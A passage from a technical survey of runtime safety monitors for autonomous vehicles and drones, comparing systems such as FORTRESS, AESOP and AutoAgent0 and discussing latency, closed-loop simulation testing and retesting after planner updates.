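Another way to avoid a long wait is to finish the slow reasoning before anything goes wrong. Ganai, Sinha and colleagues did this with FORTRESS in *Real-Time Out-of-Distribution Failure Prevention via Multi-Modal Reasoning* (2025). According to the survey *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (2025), the main difference in output is that AESOP selects from existing fallbacks, whereas FORTRESS generates new ones during operation.

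While the robot works normally, FORTRESS uses a vision-language model to find places that fit a written strategy, such as "empty, horizontal building roofs", and stores their coordinates. It also uses a reasoning model to list general kinds of danger in the surroundings, such as "near human" or "high temperature".

The system then needs a quick way to recognise those dangers. It uses embeddings again, but it compares a scene with the listed dangers instead of past scenes. For each danger φ, it sets a threshold distance Δ_φ so that nearly all descriptions of safe scenes lie further from φ than that. The hazard at a position x is

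θ_φ(x) = Δ_φ − distance(description of what is near x, φ)

where the distance is one minus the cosine similarity. A positive value means that the position is unsafe. The method can distinguish a ladder from a person standing on one, because the second description is much closer to "worker injury".

FORTRESS depends on another monitor to raise the alarm. It then searches for a path to a stored place, minimizing the highest hazard value anywhere on the path. If that value stays above zero, it tries another place or another strategy.

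The times come from tests with a drone:

| Step | When it runs | Mean time (s) |
|---|---|---|
| Find possible landing places | In advance | 5.8 |
| List dangers, depending on the model | In advance | 3.7 to 15.7 |
| Set thresholds, depending on the model | In advance | 3.9 to 5.4 |
| Check for dangers | After the alarm | 0.011 |
| Plan the path | After the alarm | 1.28 |

The response takes about 1.3 seconds on a small onboard computer. That is much faster than waiting for GPT-4, but a car at 20 m/s would still travel 26 m before it had a path. A car would need a faster computer or would have to start braking during the search.

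Ganai and colleagues also report that the quick check recognised danger more accurately than reasoning models that judged each description on the spot. They measured balanced accuracy, the average of the share of dangerous descriptions flagged and the share of safe ones passed. The first three rows show FORTRESS with different embedding models, and the last two show reasoning models used directly:

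| Method | Boat scenes | Road scenes | Walking robot on a building site |
|---|---|---|---|
| FORTRESS with Voyage AI | 0.97 | 0.89 | 0.73 |
| FORTRESS with OpenAI | 0.81 | 0.90 | 0.66 |
| FORTRESS with Qwen2 | 0.72 | 0.78 | 0.90 |
| o3-mini | 0.83 | 0.83 | 0.87 |
| o4-mini | 0.76 | 0.86 | 0.85 |

FORTRESS had the best score on every test, but with a different embedding model each time, and a designer has to choose one before knowing which scenes the vehicle will meet. With Voyage AI embeddings, FORTRESS averages 0.86 across the three tests, compared with 0.84 for o3-mini, so its main advantage is speed. The result still suggests that preparing in advance need not reduce accuracy.

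In simulated drone flights over a city, FORTRESS also found safe paths more often than a planner based on AESOP. Both systems used the same method of finding landing places, but the AESOP-based planner avoided physical obstacles on the way there and could not recognise other dangers, such as a fire.

### Advice that has gone stale

When a vehicle reasons in advance, the scene can change before it uses the result. Suppose a car searches for places to pull over with a query that takes 5.8 seconds, and starts a new query as soon as the last one ends. The newest answer then describes an image between 5.8 and 11.6 seconds old. At 20 m/s, the car has travelled 116 to 232 m since that image, so a lay-by that was 100 m ahead in it is already behind the car when the answer arrives. A drone at 1.5 m/s would have moved only 9 to 17 m, so a method that works well on a drone may not work on a fast road.

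A list of general dangers may hold for a whole district, but a free parking space may be taken within seconds. The designer can therefore give each stored answer its own expiry time and have the fast perception system check that a fallback place is still empty and reachable before the car commits to it. Ganai and colleagues acknowledge that their fallback places can't move and that each danger zone has a fixed radius. Their method doesn't yet cover a fallback such as merging into a lane of moving traffic.

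A slow monitor's verdict can also be out of date when an alarm triggers the review. AESOP's slow model assesses the scene as it was when the alarm went off, so with GPT-4 its verdict would be based on traffic from 19 seconds earlier. An outdated "continue" is riskier than an outdated "stop", which usually wastes time, because the car may drive into a hazard that has since appeared. It therefore makes sense to let permission to continue expire sooner than an order to stop, and to have a fast monitor check the next plan before the car speeds up again.

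FORTRESS can prepare only for dangers covered by its list, though the list can be long. AESOP's slow model assesses the actual scene and can find that nothing is wrong, whereas FORTRESS leaves that judgment to the monitor that raises the alarm. The two methods could be combined, so that stored places serve as the fallbacks and a slow model decides whether the car needs one.

### Slowing down to buy thinking time

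Sinha and colleagues compare their method with a driver who takes their foot off the accelerator when something looks odd. A worked example shows how much time a car can gain this way.

A car is travelling at 20 m/s when its detector detects smoke across the road 120 m ahead. The car can turn onto a side road 80 m ahead if it slows to 6 m/s or less. It can also continue or stop before the smoke, and only the slow model can determine which of the three options is best. The car would brake at a moderate 3 m/s² to turn or stop.

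If the car keeps its speed, it loses the turn first. Slowing from 20 to 6 m/s takes (400 − 36)/6 = 60.7 m, so braking must begin within the next 19.3 m, or 0.97 seconds. A full stop takes 66.7 m, so that option lasts 2.7 seconds. The table shows what happens if the car starts slowing gently as soon as the alarm sounds:

| Response to the alarm | Turn stays possible for | Stop before the smoke stays possible for |
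|---|---|---|
| Keep 20 m/s | 1.0 s | 2.7 s |
| Slow at 2 m/s² | 3.5 s | No limit; stops after 10 s, 20 m before the smoke |
| Slow at 2.5 m/s² | No limit; stops after 8 s at the side road | No limit |

These times start when the brakes respond, and the car needs about 0.2 seconds more to act on the answer. At 2 m/s², the car rolls past the side road before it stops, but at 2.5 m/s² it stops at the junction with every option still open. K then has no fixed limit as long as the car can safely stand there.

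DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, one of the judges tested earlier on driving plans, took a median of 3.75 seconds per verdict and 12.3 seconds at the 95th percentile. At the median, the verdict would arrive when the car had slowed to 10.6 m/s. If the verdict was to continue and the car regained its speed at the same rate, the false alarm would have added 1.8 seconds to the trip. At the 95th percentile, the car would be stopped at the junction for about four seconds before the verdict arrived. Either delay would be far less disruptive than an emergency stop.

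The method needs early warning, though. For the stalled van that becomes visible at 50 m, slowing gently at 2.5 m/s² would increase the slow monitor's time to decide only from 0.32 to about 0.5 seconds, which is still too short for a model that writes out its reasoning. The car therefore needs a separate fast monitor that brakes hard for nearby obstacles without waiting for the slow one.

Staying stopped at a quiet junction is usually acceptable, but on a motorway the planner would have to keep the hard shoulder or an exit within reach instead. If the detector raises an alarm every few minutes, even gentle slowing will annoy passengers and surprise the drivers behind.

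### How deployed systems divide the work

Companies with deployed systems also describe splitting processing into fast and slow parts, but they use the slow part mainly to help the planner choose a path, not to veto one.

Waymo calls its design "Think Fast and Think Slow". A fast network combines camera, lidar and radar data, while a vision-language model interprets unusual scenes. Both feed a third network, which predicts what other road users will do and produces the car's path. In Waymo's example, a vehicle is on fire but the lanes beside it are clear. The vision-language model can then send a signal that prompts the car to turn around or take another route.

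That is slow planning, while the fast monitor is Waymo's onboard layer for checking paths, described earlier. The third network also produces signals for this check, so the vision-language model may influence it indirectly, but Waymo doesn't describe the slow model itself vetoing a path. Waymo showed the same arrangement in slides from 2026.

Waymo's co-chief executive Dmitri Dolgov explained the need for the fast network in Understanding AI's *Waymo and Tesla’s self-driving systems are more similar than people think*. When an object appears from behind a parked car, he said, "Milliseconds really matter." According to the article, models that reason word by word can have long and unpredictable response times. Unpredictable delays also make K hard to set in AESOP.

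Mobileye separates its fast and slow systems more strictly. According to its *Prof. Amnon Shashua at CES 2026* (2026), the fast system makes reflexive decisions and includes the safety layer, while the slow system handles decisions that need reasoning about the whole scene but "don't affect safety". The slow system's vision-language model gives the planner structured advice and never outputs a path. TechTime's *Mobileye Develops a “Social Intelligence” Layer for Autonomous Driving Systems* reports that the fast layer runs dozens of times a second and handles steering, braking and lane keeping.

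In this arrangement, a late or invented answer from the slow model can't disable the safety layer. But scene understanding and safety are hard to separate. For example, deciding whether to drive past a burning vehicle requires understanding the whole scene, and the decision affects safety. If the planner ignores the slow model's advice or receives it too late, a fast layer that checks distances may approve the path because the lane is clear.

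NVIDIA's planner, Alpamayo, is itself the model that reasons, and it runs beside a safety-certified system for perception and planning. In January 2026, TechInformed reported chief executive Jensen Huang as saying that a "policy and safety evaluator" switches to this simpler system when confidence is low. This resembles the Simplex architecture. In June 2026, NVIDIA described the safeguards around its AI models, including automatic emergency braking, as deterministic and rule-based.

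The monitoring here is fast, and the planning is slower. The public descriptions don't explain how the evaluator measures confidence, and much depends on this. A planner may be confident and wrong, in which case the evaluator would have to detect the error from other evidence.

All these accounts come from the companies that sell the systems, and they describe designs without measuring how well the division between fast and slow models works. The cars in these accounts don't slow down to wait for a slow model's output, as AESOP's drones did. The slow models at Waymo and Mobileye provide only advice, so the car can keep following its ordinary plan when that advice is late. This avoids the problem of a missed time limit, but if only the slow model can recognise a danger, the car may not respond until the advice arrives.

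## Testing the monitors with the vehicle in the loop

Developers have to let a monitor act to find out whether it makes driving safer. In a closed-loop test, usually in a simulator, the monitor's interventions change what the vehicle does next. Many accuracy figures, including those of Yu and colleagues, come from recordings instead.

### What recorded plans leave out

A recording shows whether the monitor flagged a bad plan, but not whether the flag came in time or whether the fallback would have worked. In a test that checks only for a flag, the alert in the Tempe crash would count as a correct detection, although it sounded 0.2 seconds before impact. A recording also omits the effects of an intervention. If the monitor stops the car behind a parked lorry, the planner has to find a way round from a standstill, which it never had to do in the recorded drive, and the car is stuck if the monitor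 then rejects every way round.

A good detection score doesn't show that acting on a monitor's alarms helps. Ahmedt-Aristizabal and colleagues tested monitors on simulated robot arms using five measures of detection and timing, and 61 of the 75 verdicts were favourable. Yet in none of the 15 combinations of monitor and test set could they show that restarting the task at each alarm was better than never intervening. In one test, a timer that stopped every unfinished run at step 168 added the equivalent of 0.004 restarts per task, compared with 0.084 for a monitor that tracked the robot's progress.

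According to *Early Warning Signals for OpenVLA Failure under Visual Distribution Shift* (2026), another robot study, a deployment test must measure false alarms, misses and usable lead time (how long before the failure the warning comes). *Explaining Unreliable Perception in Automated Driving* (2025) argues that a monitor should make a car safer without making it less available, and every needless intervention reduces availability.

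### A test procedure

A closed-loop test can cover all of this in five steps:

1. Run the planner on the same routes with and without the monitor, using several random seeds. Set the monitor's thresholds on other routes.
2. Keep the simulated traffic moving while the software computes.
3. Delay each plan and verdict by the time it takes on the vehicle's own computer, including the worst delay measured.
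4. Count collisions, completed routes and needless stops separately.
5. Repeat the whole test after every change to the planner.

The second step is easy to miss because of how simulators work. In synchronous mode, CARLA advances by a short step, often 0.05 seconds, and then waits for the driving software before advancing again. A model that takes ten seconds to run therefore reacts as quickly, in simulated time, as one that takes ten milliseconds. Ji, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Software-Hardware Co-optimization for Modular E2E AV Paradigm*, point out that Bench2Drive, one of the benchmarks behind the Argus results, works this way and can't realistically model latency. They developed a simulation method that includes it.

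Pausing the simulator during planning can overstate how well a planner drives. In *DriveWLA* (2026), a planner scored 41.5 out of 100 on 436 scenarios with the simulator paused during planning, but 29.4 on the same scenarios with it running. Each plan took about 1.7 seconds, including the time to render the images, which a real car wouldn't need to do.

A simulator that runs slowly can also hide delay. *Patronus* (2026) measures its speed with the real-time factor:

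ρ = simulated time / wall-clock time

In the *Patronus* tests, the simulation advanced about 0.49 seconds for each second of wall-clock time, the time that passes in the laboratory (ρ ≈ 0.49). The driving model's median answer time of 10.9 wall-clock seconds therefore corresponded to only about 5 seconds of simulated driving.

The tester can avoid both problems by measuring the delay separately and adding it in simulated time. Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026) did this in *SWIFT* with a planner that runs a slow predictive model in the background and a fast one for each decision. After each decision, the simulator kept applying the previous throttle, brake and steering commands until the delay had passed. The table shows the averages over three runs of 220 routes.

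| Added delay | Driving score | Successful routes |
|---|---|---|
| None | 80.3 | 56.4% |
| 100 ms | 75.6 | 52.1% |
| 500 ms | 50.2 | 16.7% |
| 1,000 ms | 11.3 | 0.9% |

This test was harsh because the planner waited for each command to take effect before deciding again, so with a 1,000 ms delay it made only one decision a second. The car also repeated old commands instead of following the rest of its last plan. Delay may hurt other designs less, but a developer can't know how much without running the test.

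The simulator also has to delay the monitor's verdict. A verdict on images from time t should take effect at t + L, where L is the measured latency. For most runs, the tester can draw L at random from latencies measured on the car's computer under full load, and for a further set, use the longest latency measured. Even longer latencies may occur on the road, so the tester should also drop some verdicts to check what the car does without them.

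Simulators can also leave out delays in the vehicle. In real-car tests by Ramabadran and colleagues, the steering took a median of 4.0 seconds to complete 90% of a requested change when the car was stationary and 1.9 seconds when it was rolling, so stopping this car also delays its next turn.

### Three separate counts

Collision scores alone can make a delay seem to improve a planner's safety. When the simulator kept running in the *DriveWLA* test, the score for avoiding at-fault collisions rose from 65.8 to 73.3, but the share of the route completed fell from 55% to 43%. A car that covers less of its route probably has fewer chances to hit something.

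Needless stops are the hardest of the three to count, because the runs with and without the monitor diverge as soon as it intervenes. Terrosi, Strigini and Bondavalli (2022), in *Impact of Machine Learning on Safety Monitors*, solved this by recording each drive without the monitor and replaying the same commands with it. They therefore knew whether and when each drive crashed, and could classify every alert. They let the monitor brake only in the last two seconds before a recorded crash and counted earlier alerts as false alarms.

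A false alarm can cause a crash on the road, but not in these replays. A full test therefore needs replays to classify the alerts and free runs to show the effects of the interventions.

### The Fail2Drive benchmark

A test also needs routes on which the planner makes mistakes. *Fail2Drive* (Gerstenecker, Geiger and Renz, 2026) provides 100 pairs of CARLA routes, with an average route length of 219 m. One route in each pair contains a familiar situation. The other keeps the same location and traffic but changes one thing, such as replacing a pedestrian with an animal. There are 17 types of change.

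Across seven learned planners, the success rate was 22.8% lower on average on the changed routes. In one scenario, a wall blocks the road, usually with a picture of a road printed on it. The four strongest planners went from near-perfect scores to zero. A rule-based driver with access to the simulator's exact data succeeded on 95% of the changed routes, so they aren't impossible. Gerstenecker and colleagues don't claim that the results transfer directly to real roads.

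### AutoAgent0's fast verifier and slow recovery planner

*AutoAgent0* (2026) used this benchmark to test a system that combines a fast monitor with a slow model. The fast part is a rule-based verifier. It builds its own picture of the scene from a separate detector and gives each candidate plan a score:

score = C × A × P × (5T + 5E + 2K) / 12

- C is 0 if the plan leads to a predicted collision, and 1 otherwise. The forecast covers 1.5 seconds for vehicles and 3 seconds for pedestrians, or longer if the car needs longer to stop.
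- A is 1 if the plan ends in a driving or parking lane, 0.5 on the shoulder and 0 off the road.
- P is 0 if the plan fails the time-to-collision check because of a pedestrian, and 1 otherwise.
- T is 1 if the plan passes the time-to-collision check for all road users, and 0 otherwise.
- E measures progress, as a share of the distance the car would cover at 5 m/s, up to a maximum of 1.
- K is 1 if the plan ends within 1.5 m of a lane centre, and 0 otherwise.

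A plan needs a score of at least 0.43 to pass. If two of T, E and K are zero, the score can't exceed 5/12, or 0.42, so the verifier rejects the plan. A plan that fails only the time-to-collision check for another vehicle can still score 7/12, or 0.58, and pass.

If every candidate fails, the slow recovery planner takes over. A vision-language model, Claude Opus 5 in the main tests, uses the camera images to choose one of 15 manoeuvres, such as waiting, reversing or passing an obstacle in the next lane. A program then varies the distance and speed of that manoeuvre, and the verifier checks each version. If none passes, the model receives the reasons for the failures and chooses again. If three choices fail, the car brakes.

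The researchers added these parts one at a time to SparseDriveV2, a learned planner that they left unchanged. A route counts as successful if the car finishes without a collision, a traffic violation or a timeout.

| System | Successful routes | Collisions per route |
|---|---|---|
| Planner alone | 63.4% | 0.445 |
| With the verifier | 60.0% | 0.095 |
| With the verifier and corrected detections | 74.0% | 0.050 |
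| Full system with recovery planner | 83.4% | 0.145 |

The verifier alone prevented nearly four-fifths of the collisions, but slightly fewer routes succeeded. When it rejected a plan, the car could only brake, so in many cases the car presumably stalled instead of colliding. Success fell by about seven routes in 200, which could be chance, but the drop in collisions is far too large to be chance.

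The system corrected its detections by comparing sensors and having a vision-language model check doubtful objects, which improved both the success rate and the collision rate. Adding the recovery planner raised success by another 9.4 percentage points but nearly tripled the collision rate, because driving around a blockage is riskier than waiting behind it. The full system collided about once every 1.5 km, though the routes were deliberately difficult.

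The same trade-off appeared when the researchers changed the verifier's threshold on 34 routes. At 0.84 there were no collisions, but 12 routes timed out. At 0.43 there were two collisions and two timeouts. The sample is small, and a threshold of 0.45, nearly the same as 0.43, gave five collisions.

*AutoAgent0* doesn't count needless stops. The closest figure is how often the recovery planner started, which was once every 49 m. On a second benchmark, the share of driving segments that met limits for smooth motion fell from 93% to 76%, so passengers would notice the interventions.

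### Six other monitoring set-ups

The researchers also tested six other monitoring set-ups with the same planner and detector, adapting all six themselves. They ran each set-up once on each of 160 routes, after setting aside 40 routes to calibrate the uncertainty monitor.

| Monitor | What it does | Successful routes | Driving score |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 63.8% | 66.7 |
| Safe distance (RSS) | Brakes when the gap is too small | 55.6% | 69.5 |
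| Speed optimiser | Adjusts speed along the planned path | 48.8% | 67.7 |
| Speed and steering optimiser | Can also leave the planned path | 56.3% | 62.7 |
| Uncertainty monitor | Slows when the planner rates its candidates similarly | 46.3% | 67.6 |
| Adapted AESOP | Has a language model choose between continuing and stopping | 48.8% | 51.0 |
| AESOP with AutoAgent0's manoeuvres | Has a language model choose a manoeuvre | 61.3% | 62.6 |
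| AutoAgent0 | Verifies plans and looks for a way to continue | 83.8% | 80.7 |

Every monitor except AutoAgent0 reduced the number of successful routes. Three of them still raised the driving score, which gives credit for partly completed routes. They may have prevented collisions and left the car stuck instead, but the comparison doesn't include the collision counts needed to confirm this.

It also doesn't show that the original methods are this weak. In the researchers' versions, a monitor could replace the planner's choice only with a plan that passed the verifier and scored higher. The score rewards progress, which puts braking at a disadvantage. Suppose the car is moving at 5 m/s. A plan to continue that passes every check scores 1. A plan to brake to a stop at 4 m/s² covers about 3 m of the 20 m expected in four seconds, so it scores at most 0.65. Braking can therefore replace the original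 plan only after that plan fails one of the verifier's checks, and by then the time gained from a safe-distance rule's earlier warning may be lost.

### Two failures traced step by step

This rule for combining the monitor's request with the plan caused a crash in a scene with animals crossing the road. The safe-distance monitor correctly detected the conflict and requested braking, but the planner's original path had a higher score, so the car kept going. The monitor eventually braked the car, but too late to prevent the collision. In the same scene, AutoAgent0 stopped the car until the animals had crossed. In a Simplex architecture, the fallback doesn't need a higher score than the rejected plan to take control.

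In the other scene, a pedestrian was in the lane. The uncertainty monitor acted only after three high-risk updates in a row. Its warning lapsed before the third update, so the count returned to zero and the car hit the pedestrian. This is the weakness of persistence rules described earlier. The safe-distance monitor and the speed optimiser both avoided the collision because they reacted to the pedestrian's position rather than to the planner's uncertainty.

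A recording might have counted both warnings as correct detections, although neither prevented the crash.

### Traffic stood still while the model thought

The researchers measured how long the parts of AutoAgent0 took on a server with data-centre graphics processors:

| Operation | Median | 95th percentile |
|---|---|---|
| Verify a batch of plans | 79 ms | 153 ms |
| Run the detector | 304 ms | 939 ms |
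| Produce the planner's candidates | 397 ms | 1,327 ms |
| Recovery choice by GPT-6 Astra | 4.36 s | 6.82 s |
| Recovery choice by Claude Opus 5 | 4.69 s | 6.39 s |
| Recovery choice by Qwen3.5-9B | 8.89 s | 9.68 s |

According to the appendix of *AutoAgent0*, the simulation was paused during each recovery request. The verifier checked the model's choice against the same frozen scene, and the car acted on it one simulation step later. An answer that took more than four seconds to produce therefore reached the car within 0.05 seconds of simulated time. Only the checks on doubtful objects ran while the simulation continued.

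The simulation was also very slow. With Qwen3.5-9B as the language model, each simulated second took 16.6 seconds of wall-clock time, a real-time factor of 0.06. The planner took 14.9 of those seconds, so most of the delay came from the planner rather than the monitor. The planner and controller still ran 20 times per simulated second, even though that rate allows only 50 ms per plan and a typical plan took eight times as long.

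The 83.4% success rate therefore measures how good the system's decisions are when it has unlimited time, not whether a car could make them in traffic. The researchers say the results don't demonstrate protection during a real delay of that length. At 50 km/h, a car travels 58 m in the 4.2 seconds Opus typically took in the driving tests, more than a quarter of an average route.

The effect of a late answer would depend on what the car was doing when it requested recovery. If it had already stopped behind a blockage, the delay would mostly make the trip longer. Twelve profiled routes produced 60 recovery requests, so the waiting would add about 21 seconds to each route, compared with a median simulated duration of 39 seconds in the runs with Qwen. If the car was still moving, it would have to brake while the model computed its answer. The version without the recovery planner better indicates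 how the car would behave during that wait, but the computing time of its planner and detector wasn't counted either. When Wang and colleagues tested delays on SWIFT, a half-second delay cut route success by more than two-thirds.

The pauses also made the comparison with AESOP unequal. The adapted AESOP queried its language model while the simulation kept running, and it braked if the answer took more than one simulated second. AutoAgent0's recovery planner had no such limit. AESOP's limit was still easier to meet than it would be on the road, because at a real-time factor of 0.06, an answer that takes 8.9 seconds lasts only about half a simulated second.

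### Retesting after the planner changes

A monitor's test results apply only to the planner it was tested with. AutoAgent0 raised route success from 32.0% to 69.0% with UniAD, an older planner, from 63.4% to 83.4% with SparseDriveV2, and from 85.0% to 90.3% with BridgeDrive. The number of failed routes fell by 54%, 55% and 35%, respectively. The reduction was smallest with BridgeDrive, the best of the three planners, possibly because the monitor's scene data comes from a version of BridgeDrive's detector, so the planner and the monitor may share some errors.

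Terrosi and colleagues studied what happens when a controller keeps learning. They trained a neural network to drive a simulated car and saved it at five stages. They paired each version with the same monitor, a conventional program that brakes for obstacles detected by lidar, and tested it in 2,400 scenarios. The table compares the second and fifth versions.

| | Second version | Fifth version |
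|---|---|---|
| **Normal traffic** | | |
| Crashes per km without the monitor | 0.50 | 0.29 |
| Share of crashes the monitor prevents | 76% | 57% |
| Crashes per km with the monitor | 0.120 | 0.125 |
| **Twice as many vehicles** | | |
| Crashes per km without the monitor | 0.69 | 0.51 |
| Share of crashes the monitor prevents | 75% | 60% |
| Crashes per km with the monitor | 0.173 | 0.204 |

In the heavier traffic, further training lowered the controller's crash rate without the monitor by 26% but raised its crash rate with the monitor by 18%. The controller had learned to avoid many of the situations that the monitor handled well, so a larger share of the remaining ones were too hard for the monitor. Over 1,000 km, the second version of the controller would cause 690 crashes without the monitor, which would prevent about 517 of them, leaving 173. The fifth version would cause only 510, but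 the monitor would prevent 306, leaving 204.

A developer who retested only the controller would have underestimated the crash rate with the monitor running. Averaged over all traffic levels, combining the new controller's crash rate with the monitor's old success rate predicts 0.107 crashes per kilometre, 39% below the actual 0.174.

The monitor still reduced crashes for every version, but this was guaranteed because it couldn't cause any in this test. The controller was also crude and crashed far more often than any real car. Terrosi and colleagues present the result as proof that the problem can occur and make no claim about how common it is. They conclude that developers should test the controller and monitor together after every change to the learned part.

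Retraining the monitor together with the planner may reduce unsafe runs. *Anytime-Valid Runtime Monitoring of Learned Barrier Certificates* (2026) describes a monitor based on a learned function that separates safe states from unsafe ones. Retraining that function and the controller together cut unsafe runs on one simulated system from 42.88% to 0.04%. Both figures come from the same starting states, so a developer would also want to test new ones.

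Retesting requires more driving as the planner improves, because crashes become rarer. To estimate the share of crashes a monitor prevents to within ten percentage points, with 95% confidence, a tester needs about 90 situations in which the planner would crash without the monitor. If one occurs every 1,000 km, the tester needs 90,000 km of simulated driving. At 50 km/h and AutoAgent0's simulation speed, this would take one simulator more than three years. Developers can run many simulators in parallel, or start the runs shortly before difficult situations, as Fail2Drive's short routes do. But a fixed set of routes gradually becomes a less useful test if developers keep adjusting the planner and monitor to pass it, so each retest should include some routes that have not been used with either.
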